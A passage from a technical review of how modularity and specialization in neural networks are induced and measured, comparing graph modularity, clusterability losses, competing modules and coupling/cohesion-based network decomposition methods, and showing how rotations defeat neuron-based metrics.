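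The weight mask measure uses only the trained weights. An algorithm searches for the 5% of them that recognize a given digit best when the rest are set to zero. If most of these weights are in one subnetwork, that subnetwork specializes in the digit. The correlation measure compares a subnetwork's activity on pairs of inputs that share one digit. If the activity is similar when the shared digit is the subnetwork's own, but not when it is the other digit, the subnetwork is specialized.

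Each measure gives a subnetwork a score *a* for its own digit and a score *b* for the other. Specialization is

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

which is 0 if the subnetwork treats the digits equally and 1 if it deals only with its own. If the retrained outputs named a subnetwork's own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 60% of the time, for example, its specialization would be 0.2.

In ten repeats of the experiment, the retraining and correlation measures started to rise only when *Q* was above 0.49, with fewer than 100 connections in each direction. The weight mask measure rose earlier, but only slightly until *Q* reached about 0.4. A network with a *Q* of 0.35 could have almost no specialization. The networks performed well on the main task at every level of *p*, so a failure to learn does not explain the result.

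The threshold looks so extreme partly because going from 100 connections to one changes *Q* by only 0.01, even though it greatly reduces what the subnetworks can exchange. The task requires them to share only one bit, and a single connection carries a number at every step, so 100 connections leave a lot of room for sharing everything else. Stevens and colleagues wrote in 1974 that coupling depends on what passes through a connection, which *Q* does not measure. Béna and Goodman suggested that a task requiring more communication might move the threshold. Either way, a *Q* of 0.35 or 0.45 alone is not enough to infer that a network's parts do different things.

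### When specialization appears

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with only 25 neurons in each module, which left the network little spare capacity. This time they used a separately trained network to try to read each digit from a module's activity, and they replaced the weight mask with an ablation test. In that test, they trained one set of outputs to read both digits from both modules, then silenced a module and recorded which digit was read less accurately. They also corrected the scores for chance. The result was much the same, with only weak specialization even when *Q* was above 0.4.

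They then varied other conditions, including how separable the two digits were, to find out what does produce specialization. When the two images usually showed the same digit, the modules did not specialize, because recognizing one digit usually revealed the other. Specialization was stronger when the inputs were letters and each module's letters came from a different part of the alphabet, so that learning to read one set helped less with the other.

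Scarce resources also encouraged specialization. The main factor was the number of connections between modules when each module received only its own image, and the number of neurons when both modules received both images. In the second case, modules specialized once each was too small to recognize both digits by itself. This makes sense because the loss doesn't push modules to divide the work if each can recognize both digits.

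The modules also specialized more when they shared outputs than when they had separate ones. With separate outputs, one module often ended up making all the decisions, which required it to know both digits. A module that decides while another supplies information is arguably specialized too, but the measures used here would not detect this kind of specialization.

Specialization also changed while a network was running. With many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the images had noise that changed at every step, it kept falling, probably because each step brought new information that was useful to share. In another test, the digits appeared at random times, and a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialize in the other module's digit. Because the connections were fixed, *Q* stayed the same throughout these runs, and no score computed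 from those connections could have tracked the changes.

These networks are tiny and their task is artificial, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that *Q* may not be the best measure of structure. They also tested only the two modules they had built, so they could have missed a specialized group of neurons spread across both.

### Penalties on connections and activity

Instead of removing connections in advance, researchers can add a penalty to the loss and let training decide which connections to keep. An early example is brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, based on the cost of long connections in the brain. They gave every neuron a position in space and added the penalty

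*λ* Σ *d*ᵢⱼ |*w*ᵢⱼ|

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between neurons *i* and *j*, and *λ* sets the strength. From time to time, the algorithm also swaps neurons within a layer if that shortens the connections. On a task with two unrelated formulas that used different inputs, the network split into two separate parts, one for each formula. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%.

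Another of Liu and colleagues' networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. A drawing of its connections showed three separate groups of neurons, but removing one group cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Most answers needed all three groups, which the researchers compared to a vote. The groups therefore did not have separate jobs, even though they hardly connected to each other before the output. The researchers described their problems as small-scale toys.

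*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* got clearer results with a similar penalty. It trained networks with two layers of 32 neurons to move through small grid worlds. Separate groups of neurons formed for moving along each axis, though the success rate fell somewhat, and changing the weights confirmed what each group did. As with the two formulas, the task had parts that used different inputs. In a game where the agent had to reach the correct key of two, both groups continued to use the input that identified the key, because both needed it.

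A penalty can also work without distances. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three layers of 300 neurons on five related arithmetic tasks, such as *a* + *b*, *ab* and *a*². They penalized the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to zero. To find the weights that mattered for a task, they silenced each weight in turn and measured how much the task's output changed. Keeping only the most important weights for one task largely preserved performance on that task and worsened it on the others.

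They also scored how concentrated each weight's influence was on a single task. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one, while the first layer stayed much less specialized. The deep layers may have had an advantage because each task had its own output neurons, so weights near the outputs could more easily affect just one task. Penalizing squared weights, a more common technique, had a much weaker effect.

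Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, offer an explanation for the weakness of squared penalties. Their network had four inputs and four outputs, with each output depending on only one input. During training they added random noise to the activity of each neuron. Noise of a constant size did not divide the network, but noise that grew with a neuron's activity produced four separate groups. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise increases the expected error by

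*σ*² Σ *w*ₖⱼ² |*h*ⱼ|^*α*

where *h*ⱼ is the activity of hidden neuron *j*, *w*ₖⱼ is its weight to output *k*, and *σ* sets the strength of the noise. If *α* is 0, the noise has a constant size and the formula is just a penalty on squared weights. A network can then mix the four signals and separate them again later at no extra cost, since mixing need not change the sum of the squares. If *α* is above 0, the penalty depends on activity as well as weights, and mixing becomes expensive in a network with nonlinear neurons. The method needs a lot of data, though. The number of training examples required grows exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task.

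### The clusterability loss

The penalties so far leave it to training to decide where the boundaries go. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, fixed the clusters early in training and penalized the connections between them. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, a 2025 follow-up by Golechha and four colleagues, refined the measure. It defines the clusterability of a layer as

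*C* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ² (*i* and *j* in the same cluster) / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ² (all *i* and *j*)

and subtracts *λC* from the usual loss. The four-neuron network from the previous section, with weights of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, has a *C* of 2/2.02, or 0.99. With four clusters of equal size, randomly arranged weights would give about 0.25. Unlike an n-cut found by spectral clustering, *C* needs no search, because the clusters can simply be equal blocks of neurons chosen before training. Gradient descent can then increase it directly.

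The penalty had a large effect on structure. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, two passes of further training on Wikipedia text raised *C* for four clusters from 0.24 to 0.97. The 2024 paper used a version of the measure without squares and reported 0.99 for a small image network that performed about as well as before.

Clustering also made circuits smaller. A circuit here is what remains after an algorithm removes every connection that does not help the network recognize a particular class. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more weights than those in the clustered one. The follow-up argued that missing connections could not explain this, since only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights ran between clusters. This argument is weak because the circuits contained no more than about 1% of the network's weights, or roughly 2,700, so removing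 up to a thousand could make a real difference to their size.

The two papers reached opposite conclusions about specialization. In 2024, Golechha and colleagues turned clusters on and off one at a time and found that particular clusters were enough, or nearly enough, to recognize particular classes. They concluded that the clusters had specialized, but they did not run the same test on a network trained without the penalty. The follow-up, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reports that test and finds that arbitrary groups of neurons in an ordinary network specialized in classes too. A version of the language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions showed hardly any specialization with or without the penalty, and performed worse with it. The follow-up concludes that the modules did not bring the expected benefits for interpretability.

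In GPT-2, no single cluster in the modular model could produce the right prediction for 80% of test samples, a much worse result than for ordinary GPT-2. This is probably because the penalty applies to one layer of weights at a time. Neurons in different clusters can still exchange information through the rest of the network, so a *C* of 0.97 within a layer is a poor measure of how much the clusters depend on each other overall.

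Other researchers have penalized the information shared between groups of neurons instead of the connections between them. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) trained recurrent networks to separate two mixed signals while reducing the mutual information between two groups of neurons, a measure of how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. A score for the extent to which each group connected to its own output rose from 0.02 to 0.17, though it varied a lot between runs.

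### Groups of neurons that compete for inputs

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules, without penalizing connections. For each image, the network computes the strength of each module's response, *E*ₖ, which is the square root of the sum of the module's squared activations. It keeps the output of the strongest module and sets the outputs of the other three to zero. Mixture-of-experts large language models also use only some of their parts for each input, but they normally choose them with a separate trained router.

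Left alone, such a network might send every image to the same module, because a module that wins more often also receives more training. To prevent this, the method turns the strengths into shares *q*ₖ that add up to 1, and the loss becomes

*L* = *L*_task + *α* [average *H*(*q*) − *H*(average *q*)]

where *H*(*q*) = −Σ *q*ₖ log *q*ₖ is the entropy of the shares. Entropy is 0 if one module has the whole share and highest if all modules have equal shares. The first term in brackets therefore favors a clear winner for each image, and the second favors equal use of the modules over many images. Neither uses the correct labels. In the main version, the modules also compete for neurons, since each has a width that training can adjust within a fixed total.

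To measure specialization, Rossigneux and Haroun calculated the mutual information between an image's class and the module that responds most strongly to it. It is 0 if knowing the module doesn't help predict the class. With four equally used modules, it reaches its maximum of log 4, or 1.39, if the same module responds most strongly to all images of a class. The table compares their method with an ordinary network and with one trained using the clusterability loss. ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100 are sets of photographs in 100 classes.

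| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Class information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary training | 58.77% | 0.036 |
| ImageNet-100 | Clusterability loss | 57.67% | 0.049 |
| ImageNet-100 | Competing modules | 57.84% | 0.649 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | 47.76% | 0.114 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clusterability loss | 49.00% | 0.139 |
| CIFAR-100 | Competing modules | 48.94% | 0.493 |

Competition lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on ImageNet-100, and on CIFAR-100 the differences in accuracy were smaller than the variation between runs. On ImageNet-100, competition produced 13 times as much class information as the clusterability loss. Broadly similar classes, such as different kinds of dog, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. With 16 modules instead of four, class information rose to 1.30, which is still about 47% of the maximum, and accuracy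 fell by about one percentage point.

Ablation is a fairer test than the comparison of class information, which favors competition because only that method trained the modules to respond with different strengths to different images. For each module, Rossigneux and Haroun took the classes that most often produced the strongest response in it, switched the module off, and compared the loss of accuracy on those classes with the loss on all others. They did this in one network of each kind, using the second and third fully connected layers. Losses are in percentage points.

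| Method | Layer | Loss on the module's own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference | Classes in the largest module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 | 39 |
| Clusterability loss | Second | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 | 69 |
| Competing modules | Second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 | 28 |
| Ordinary training | Third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 | 45 |
| Clusterability loss | Third | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 | 86 |
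| Competing modules | Third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 | 28 |

Even the ordinary network shows a difference, as expected, since switching off the neurons that respond most to a class should harm that class most. Competition did hardly better than ordinary training in the second layer, despite the large gain in class information there, but it clearly helped in the third. The clusterability loss roughly doubled the difference in both layers, which goes against the finding that its clusters are no more specialized than arbitrary groups. But it also left one module with 86 of the 100 classes in the third layer, which is hardly a useful division. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because there was only one network of each kind.

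The modules could work alone only if training had forced them to. In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun kept the competition terms in the loss but left all four modules on during training. The strongest module's output still contained a lot of information about the class, but accuracy fell when only that module stayed on. The modules had come to depend on one another during training, so they were specialized but not independent.

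Although these networks classify photographs into 100 classes, most experiments divide only one or two layers near the output. Moving the competition to the first fully connected layer reduced accuracy from 58.80% to 57.16% in a single run, while accuracy rose slightly with competition in the third layer. Rossigneux and Haroun think the earlier layer computes general features that many classes need, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding that early layers stay shared even under a strong penalty.

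## Coupling and cohesion used as training losses

Software engineers have also divided neural networks, mainly to reuse the parts. A developer who only needs to tell cats from dogs would waste computation by running all of a published network that recognizes ten kinds of object. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (2020), Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan cut trained classifiers into one module per class. They used neuron activity to decide which weights mattered for a class and set the others to zero. Their follow-up, *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021), extended the idea to convolutional networks.

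The 2020 modules kept about 76% of the weights. The removed weights stayed in memory as zeros, so each module took up as much space as the whole network. In *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023), Qi, Sun and colleagues instead removed whole kernels, the filters of a convolutional network. Their method, CNNSplitter, searches for a set of kernels for each class, favoring sets that recognize the class accurately and differ from the sets for other classes. Its modules still kept 57% of the kernels. Ordinary training does not reward a network for using different kernels for different classes, so the same group next tried to build the division into training.

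### Kernel sets, masks and losses

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modularizing while Training*, took the terms cohesion and coupling from software engineering and defined both by the overlap between sets of kernels. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of kernels in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The cohesion of a class's module is the Jaccard index between the sets of kernels used by two images of that class, averaged over all pairs of such images. The coupling between two modules is the Jaccard index of their kernel sets.

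Suppose three images of cats use the kernels {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. The first two sets are identical, and the other two pairs each share two kernels out of four. Cohesion is therefore (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.67. The cat module contains every kernel that any cat image uses, {1, 2, 3, 4}. If the dog module is {4, 5, 6}, the two modules share one kernel out of six, so their coupling is 0.17.

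To determine which kernels an image uses, Qi and colleagues attached a mask generator to each convolutional layer. The generator is a small layer, trained with the network, that takes a summary of the convolutional layer's input and produces a number from 0 to 1 for each kernel. The network multiplies each kernel's output by its number, so an image uses only the kernels whose numbers are above 0.

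Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, and sets of kernels do not. The loss therefore replaces the Jaccard index with the cosine similarity of two masks, which is 0 if they have no active kernel in common and 1 if their numbers are in the same proportions:

*L* = *L*_task + *α*(1 − *S*_within) + *βS*_between

Here *S*_within is the average similarity of masks for images of the same class, and *S*_between is the average for images of different classes. The constants *α* and *β* set the strength of the two penalties.

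After training, the method keeps a kernel in a class's module only if more than 90% of the class's training images use it, and then deletes the mask generators. In the example, this would leave only kernels 1 and 2 in the cat module. Cohesion computed on the remaining kernels would rise to 1, and coupling with a dog module of {4, 5, 6} would fall to 0. The threshold also affects the published scores. In one network, raising it from 10% to 90% increased cohesion from 0.86 to 0.94 and reduced coupling from 0.36 to 0.24, with no change to the training.

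### Reusing the modules

Qi and colleagues trained two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Average accuracy was 94.34% with ordinary training and 93.29% with the extra losses. Modules kept an average of 20.5% of the kernels, with an average cohesion of 0.96 and an average coupling of 0.24. In a separate comparison on smaller networks, their method took about twice as long as ordinary training.

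They then reused the modules on tasks with fewer classes. For each task they merged the modules for the chosen classes, added a new output layer, and fine-tuned the result for a few passes through the original training images of those classes.

| Classes in the task | Kernels kept | Computation saved | Accuracy of whole network | Accuracy of reused modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 80% | 99.25% | 99.25% |
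| 3 | 50% | 63% | 98.46% | 98.01% |
| 5 | 64% | 47% | 96.34% | 95.68% |
| 10 | 83% | 31% | 94.34% | 93.29% |

For a two-class task, a developer can delete two-thirds of the kernels and cut computation by four-fifths without losing accuracy. This result is useful even if one doesn't accept the definitions of coupling and cohesion.

It is much weaker evidence that the kernels specialize in their classes, because fine-tuning could have supplied much of the ability. One control would be to fine-tune the ship and truck modules to tell cats from dogs. If they did as well as the cat and dog modules, the kernels would be general-purpose. Another control would be to prune an ordinary network to the same size and fine-tune it. Qi and colleagues ran neither comparison, though they discuss pruning as a technique with a different aim.

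Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, measured what the modules can do without fine-tuning. They also proposed MODA, which has no mask generators and applies similar losses directly to the activations, so that images of one class activate similar neurons and images of different classes activate different ones. A third loss penalizes total activity to reduce the number of neurons that respond. MODA also divides fully connected layers, which modularizing-while-training does not.

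The table shows their results for VGG16, averaged over tasks with different numbers of classes. Overlap is the percentage of the network's weights that two modules share. GradSplitter is a successor to CNNSplitter that searches by gradient descent, and INCITE is another method for dividing networks after training.

| Method | Module size, CIFAR-10 | Overlap, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
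|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary training | 100% | – | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| MODA | 2.7% | 1.4% | 94.5% | 78.2% |
| Modularizing while training | 52.2% | 50.5% | 47.9% | 6.8% |
| GradSplitter | 58.7% | 55.3% | 94.7% | 47.3% |
| INCITE | 52.0% | 51.0% | 73.8% | 39% |

Without fine-tuning, the modules of Qi and colleagues were right less than half the time on CIFAR-10 and hardly ever on CIFAR-100. This is probably because the mask generators were deleted, though neither group tested that explanation. During training, the mask generators switched off the dog kernels for cat images. In the merged network, the kernels of both modules run on every image, which never happened in training. If this explanation is right, the modules depended heavily on a component that the coupling score leaves out. In MODA, neurons have to become inactive without mask generators, so extracting a module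 removes nothing that controlled it.

The table also shows that low overlap isn't necessary for reuse. Three methods have overlaps between 50% and 56%, but their accuracies on CIFAR-10 range from 48% to 95%. GradSplitter has the highest overlap and slightly higher accuracy than MODA. That accuracy is partly due to a small classifier in each module, trained to work with the others. On the harder CIFAR-100, however, only MODA matched the whole network.

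Ngo and colleagues also used modules to repair weak networks. They took a small network that was poor at one class, ran a module from a stronger network alongside it, and replaced the weak network's score for that class with the module's. They then trained a small calibration layer for a few passes to adjust all the scores. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on average for the target class and by 3.5 for the other classes. The rival method in this comparison used the same modules without the calibration layer and gained much less, which is evidence that calibration helped. They did not compare the module with the whole stronger network, which would have been necessary to show that modularity helped.

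Test accuracy may be too lenient a measure of how well a network has been divided. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* notes that two networks can have similar accuracy but place the boundaries between classes differently. It therefore requires the recombined parts to agree with the original network on inputs close to those boundaries, where a slight change can alter the answer. The parts must also be smaller than the original and overlap little. Transformers for language largely met this standard, while vision models often failed it. Nearly all the experiments on reusing modules used images.

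### Vision transformers and tasks without classes

*NeMo* (Bi, Qi and colleagues, 2025; published in a software engineering journal in 2026) extended the method to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Transformers have no convolution kernels to divide into modules, and they have too few attention heads to divide instead. One vision transformer considered in the paper has 96 heads in 12 layers, so ten modules without overlap would average fewer than ten heads each and have none in some layers. NeMo therefore puts masks on individual neurons, of which its main networks have 41,472.

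Bi and colleagues found that simply adding up the losses worked poorly with so many neurons. They used a form of contrastive learning, a technique that pulls similar examples together and pushes different ones apart:

*L* = *L*_task − *α* log[*C* / (*C* + *K*)]

*C* is the average of e^(*S*/*τ*) over classes, where *S* is the similarity of masks within a class. *K* is the same average over pairs of classes, where *S* is the similarity between the two classes' masks. Because *τ* is small (0.2), the exponential makes the most similar pairs of classes count far more in *K* than the rest, so training concentrates on separating them.

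Across two kinds of vision transformer and three datasets, average accuracy fell from 88.27% to 87.04%. Modules kept 11.6% of the neurons, with a cohesion of 0.93 and a coupling of 0.14. Ordinary training reached only 77% or 78% on CIFAR-10, so the networks were not strong. On two-class tasks, the merged and fine-tuned modules kept 14% of the weights and reached 96.6% accuracy. Bi and colleagues compared this with the older method, which kept 25% of the weights and reached 96.5%, but they did not compare it with the whole network.

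They also divided CodeBERT, a language model for computer code, into modules for six programming languages. After fine-tuning to detect duplicated Java code, the Java module was right 96.55% of the time with 44% of the neurons, compared with 98.57% for the whole model. They called this comparable, although the error rate more than doubled. They did not report how a module for another language, such as Python, would have done on Java.

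The results were worse where the classes were less separable. In a network that locates objects in satellite and aerial images, the modules for four kinds of object had a cohesion of 0.999 but a coupling of 0.78, so they consisted mostly of the same neurons. On ImageNet, accuracy fell as the number of classes grew, which Bi and colleagues attributed to each class having fewer neurons available. They also expect difficulty with models that generate text, where the method would need a new mask for every word, and with the many tasks that have no clear classes. Because the loss defines modules by class, someone must list the classes before it can be used.

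### How much of the coupling is size

Coupling measured by overlap depends strongly on module size. If two modules each contain a share *p* of the kernels, chosen at random, they have about *p*² of all kernels in common and together contain about 2*p* − *p*². Their expected coupling is the ratio of the two, about *p* / (2 − *p*). A method can therefore reduce coupling by using fewer kernels, without separating the classes. The software studies have the same size confounding, but here one can calculate the coupling that size alone would produce.

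The table applies the formula to two published comparisons. Qi and colleagues used two small convolutional networks to compare CNNSplitter with modularizing while training. Bi and colleagues used vision transformers to compare NeMo with modularizing while training. The last column is calculated from the average module size.

| Method | Share of kernels or neurons in a module | Coupling | Coupling of random sets of that size |
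|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSplitter | 56.8% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Modularizing while training | 14.6% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Modularizing while training, transformers | 26.4% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| NeMo, transformers | 11.0% | 0.16 | 0.06 |

In the first comparison, coupling fell by 0.36, and the smaller modules alone would account for a fall of about 0.32. In the second, it fell by 0.09, the amount expected from module size alone. So these comparisons give little reason to think the better-scoring method separates the classes better, rather than using fewer parts.

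All four methods also produced more overlap than random sets would have, probably because the classes share the early layers. In MODA's version of VGG16 for CIFAR-10, two modules overlapped in more than 99% of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers, and in less than 0.15% in each of the last three. Random sets matched to the modules layer by layer would therefore be a fairer comparison, and might overlap at least as much as the real modules.

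MODA's overlap figures also need to be compared with the size of its modules. The reported overlap is 1.4% of the network's weights, and each module contains only 2.7%, so two modules have about half their weights in common. On two sets of ImageNet photographs with 100 classes each, its VGG16 modules contained 8% or 9% of the weights and shared around nine-tenths of those with one another. Here MODA had mostly pruned the network for the whole task instead of dividing it by class. Its ResNet18 modules for the same photographs contained 98% or 99% of the network, so their good accuracy isn't evidence of how well MODA divides a network.

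Measured coupling also depends on which parts are compared. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues reported a coupling of 0.18 between sets of kernels. When Ngo and colleagues reran the method, its modules had a Jaccard index of about 0.94, calculated from their weights. More than half the weights in that version of VGG16 were in fully connected layers, which the method copies into every module.

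### Shared parts and dependence

In software, LCOM compares the methods of a class with each other. The cohesion score of Qi and colleagues instead measures how consistently the images of one class use the same kernels. It doesn't compare the kernels with each other, so if every cat image uses the same 100 kernels, cohesion is 1, even if 50 of them detect fur, the other 50 detect grass, and the two groups are unrelated.

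Cohesion is also 1 if every image of every class uses every kernel, which is close to what ordinary networks do. Qi and colleagues counted a kernel in an ordinary network as used if its output contained any nonzero value. A kernel outputs a value for each position in an image, so nearly every kernel counted as used. Cohesion was therefore high throughout ordinary training, and so was coupling. Since an undivided network also scores high, a cohesion of 0.96 doesn't show improvement. The cohesion loss is still useful, because without it cohesion fell quickly as the other loss reduced coupling.

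The coupling score has a different problem, which is that it counts parts that belong to both modules, whereas CBO counts classes that use each other. By this score, two Java classes that call each other constantly but have no code in common would have a coupling of 0. The closest match in the 1974 account is the danger of modules that share memory, which also exists in networks. If retraining kernel 4 improves the recognition of cats, it may damage the recognition of dogs. But the score doesn't count communication between modules, as when a kernel in the cat module sends its output to a kernel in the dog module in the next layer. The clusterability loss does penalize connections between groups of neurons, but it can't measure sharing because it assigns each neuron to exactly one group.

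Unequal sizes also distort the Jaccard index. If a module lies entirely within another four times its size, their coupling is only 0.25.

### Learning the same function twice

When two parts of a program need the same calculation, a programmer writes it once and lets both call it. A training loss that rewards low overlap would penalize this sharing. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) found that networks tend to learn the same calculation separately for each use, even without such a loss.

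The researchers trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask to keep as few weights as possible while the network still performed one chosen function. In one experiment, the network received four two-digit numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and had to output the last two digits of *a* + *b* and of *c* + *d*. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs but were otherwise the same problem, so the network could have learned one adder and used it for both. To make this possible in an ordinary feedforward network, they presented one pair of numbers at a time.

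The network learned addition twice, once for *a* + *b* and once for *c* + *d*. Removing every weight that the mask had kept for *a* + *b* cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on *c* + *d* was still 94%. In a recurrent network, the two accuracies after removal were 2% and 100%. The two modules are independent and would do very well on the coupling score and on an ablation test. But a programmer would see duplicated code, and merging the copies into one adder would raise the coupling score.

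How much functions shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on whether the functions were alike. When a network had to add or multiply the same two numbers, using the same output units for both, the operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. In another experiment, a network learned to read handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled, with a new shuffle for each task. It could have relearned only the first layer each time and reused the rest, but it mostly used unused weights until few were left.

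A coupling loss may well encourage this kind of duplication. Cats and dogs both have fur, and a network can lower the loss by learning a separate fur detector for each. None of the three groups that used such losses checked for copies, which they could have done by comparing the responses of kernels in different modules. The decline on ImageNet is what one would expect if classes that used to share detectors each needed their own, but it could have other causes.

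Csordás and colleagues also found specialization in convolutional networks that were not trained to be modular. They removed the weights that only one CIFAR-10 class needed, except those in the output layer. Accuracy dropped considerably on that class and changed little on the others. This result may be compatible with the finding that ordinary networks use most of their kernels for every class, because a single kernel can contain thousands of weights and two classes may rely on different weights within it.

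### Programs refactored to improve a metric

Software engineers have also optimized their metrics directly. *Experimental Assessment of Software Metrics Using Automated Refactoring* (Ó Cinnéide, Tratt and colleagues, 2012) first reported the refactoring experiments described earlier, which kept a change only if it improved a cohesion metric. This method, hill climbing, resembles gradient descent on a cohesion loss but is cruder.

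LCOM5 improved after about half of the changes the search kept and worsened after the other half. The number of improvements the search found also depended on which changes it could make. Most of them involve inheritance, so it found more than 1,000 improvements in a drawing program where 86% of the classes inherit from another class, but 13 in a program of similar size where only 6% do. Similarly, gradient descent can reduce a coupling loss by using fewer kernels, whether or not that separates the classes.

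Ó Cinnéide and colleagues did not claim that the refactored programs were better designed, since they only wanted to study the metrics. Simons, Singer and White (2015), in *Search-based Refactoring*, compared professional software engineers' opinions of software with metrics that refactoring tools commonly optimize, and found little or no correlation. The engineers could be wrong, and their opinions do not directly measure defects, but the result does not support the idea that a program improves when a tool raises its score.

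The work on networks has an advantage here because researchers measured the accuracy of modules on a new task, an outcome that does not depend on the metric. But the published comparisons change module size, overlap and training method at once. To find out whether low coupling itself helps, researchers could train networks with and without the coupling loss, cut modules of equal size from both, fine-tune them equally, and compare their accuracy.

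## Functions that occupy subspaces instead of neurons

The network metrics in the last three sections take neurons, filters or individual weights as the parts to group. This works only if each function has parts of its own. Many networks instead use distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity over many neurons represents a piece of information, and each of those neurons also helps represent other information. Two functions can then be completely independent while using the same neurons.

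A layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so a layer of 100 neurons gives a point in 100 dimensions. A later layer can respond to the point's position along any direction in this space, including diagonal ones. A subspace is a set of such directions, like a plane within ordinary space. Two functions can be separate because they depend on different subspaces.

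### A tangled graph with two separate functions

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no activation function *f*. The first hidden neuron copies *x*₁ and passes it to *y*₁, and the second copies *x*₂ and passes it to *y*₂. All four connections have a weight of 1. The n-cut adds up the share of each group's weight that leaves the group. With each path as a group, the n-cut is 0 because no connection crosses between the paths.

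Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees:

*h*₁ = 0.71(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = 0.71(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

and undo the rotation in the next layer:

*y*₁ = 0.71(*h*₁ + *h*₂), *y*₂ = 0.71(*h*₂ − *h*₁)

where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. Inputs of 3 and 1 give hidden activations of 1.41 and 2.83 and outputs of 3 and 1, exactly as before, and the same is true of any other inputs. But the network now has eight connections, all with weights of size 0.71. In each path, half of the total weight at its neurons belongs to connections that leave the path. The n-cut is therefore 1, and no other division into two groups gives a lower one.

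The other scores from earlier sections change just as much:

| Measure | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| n-cut | 0 | 1 |
| Graph modularity *Q* | 0.5 (the maximum for two groups) | 0 |
| Clusterability *C* of each layer | 1 | 0.5 |
| Jaccard index of the hidden neurons that the two outputs use | 0 | 1 |

Comparing the rotated network with shuffled copies wouldn't help, because all the weights have the same size and shuffling them leaves the graph unchanged.

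Ablating neurons is misleading too. With inputs of 3 and 1, silencing *h*₁ changes both outputs to 2, which makes the two functions appear to share machinery. Ablating a direction correctly shows that they are separate. The input *x*₁ moves the hidden activations along the direction (0.71, 0.71). Subtracting the activations' component in that direction leaves −0.71 and 0.71, and the outputs become 0 and 1, so the first output loses its signal while the second is unchanged.

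As Qian and colleagues argued, a penalty on squared weights does not discourage this kind of mixing, and here the sum of the squares is 4 in both networks. The sum of the absolute weights is 4 in the separated network and 5.66 in the mixed one, so a penalty on absolute weights would favor the separated network.

### Where rotations are allowed

In a linear layer, any invertible map, not only a rotation, can change the coordinates without changing the model's behavior. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Multiplying all the embeddings by an invertible matrix *M* and the next layer's weights by its inverse changes the embeddings' coordinates, but the model behaves identically.

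A transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing what the model computes, as long as the weights are changed to match. The stream is a list of numbers for each word that every layer reads from and adds its results to. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this works. In a layer that computes *W*_out *σ*(*W*_in *x*), where *x* is the stream and *σ* is a nonlinear function, rotating the stream to *Qx* and replacing the input weights with *W*_in *Q*ᵀ leaves the input to *σ* unchanged, because *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity. Replacing the output weights with *QW*_out then rotates the layer's result to match the stream. For the whole model to stay the same, the embeddings, every layer and the output weights must share one rotation, as *ARO* (2026) points out.

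Which transformations of the stream are allowed depends on how the model rescales it between layers. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the stream by its size, which a rotation doesn't change but a general invertible map does. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out one direction, so LayerNorm does not allow every rotation.

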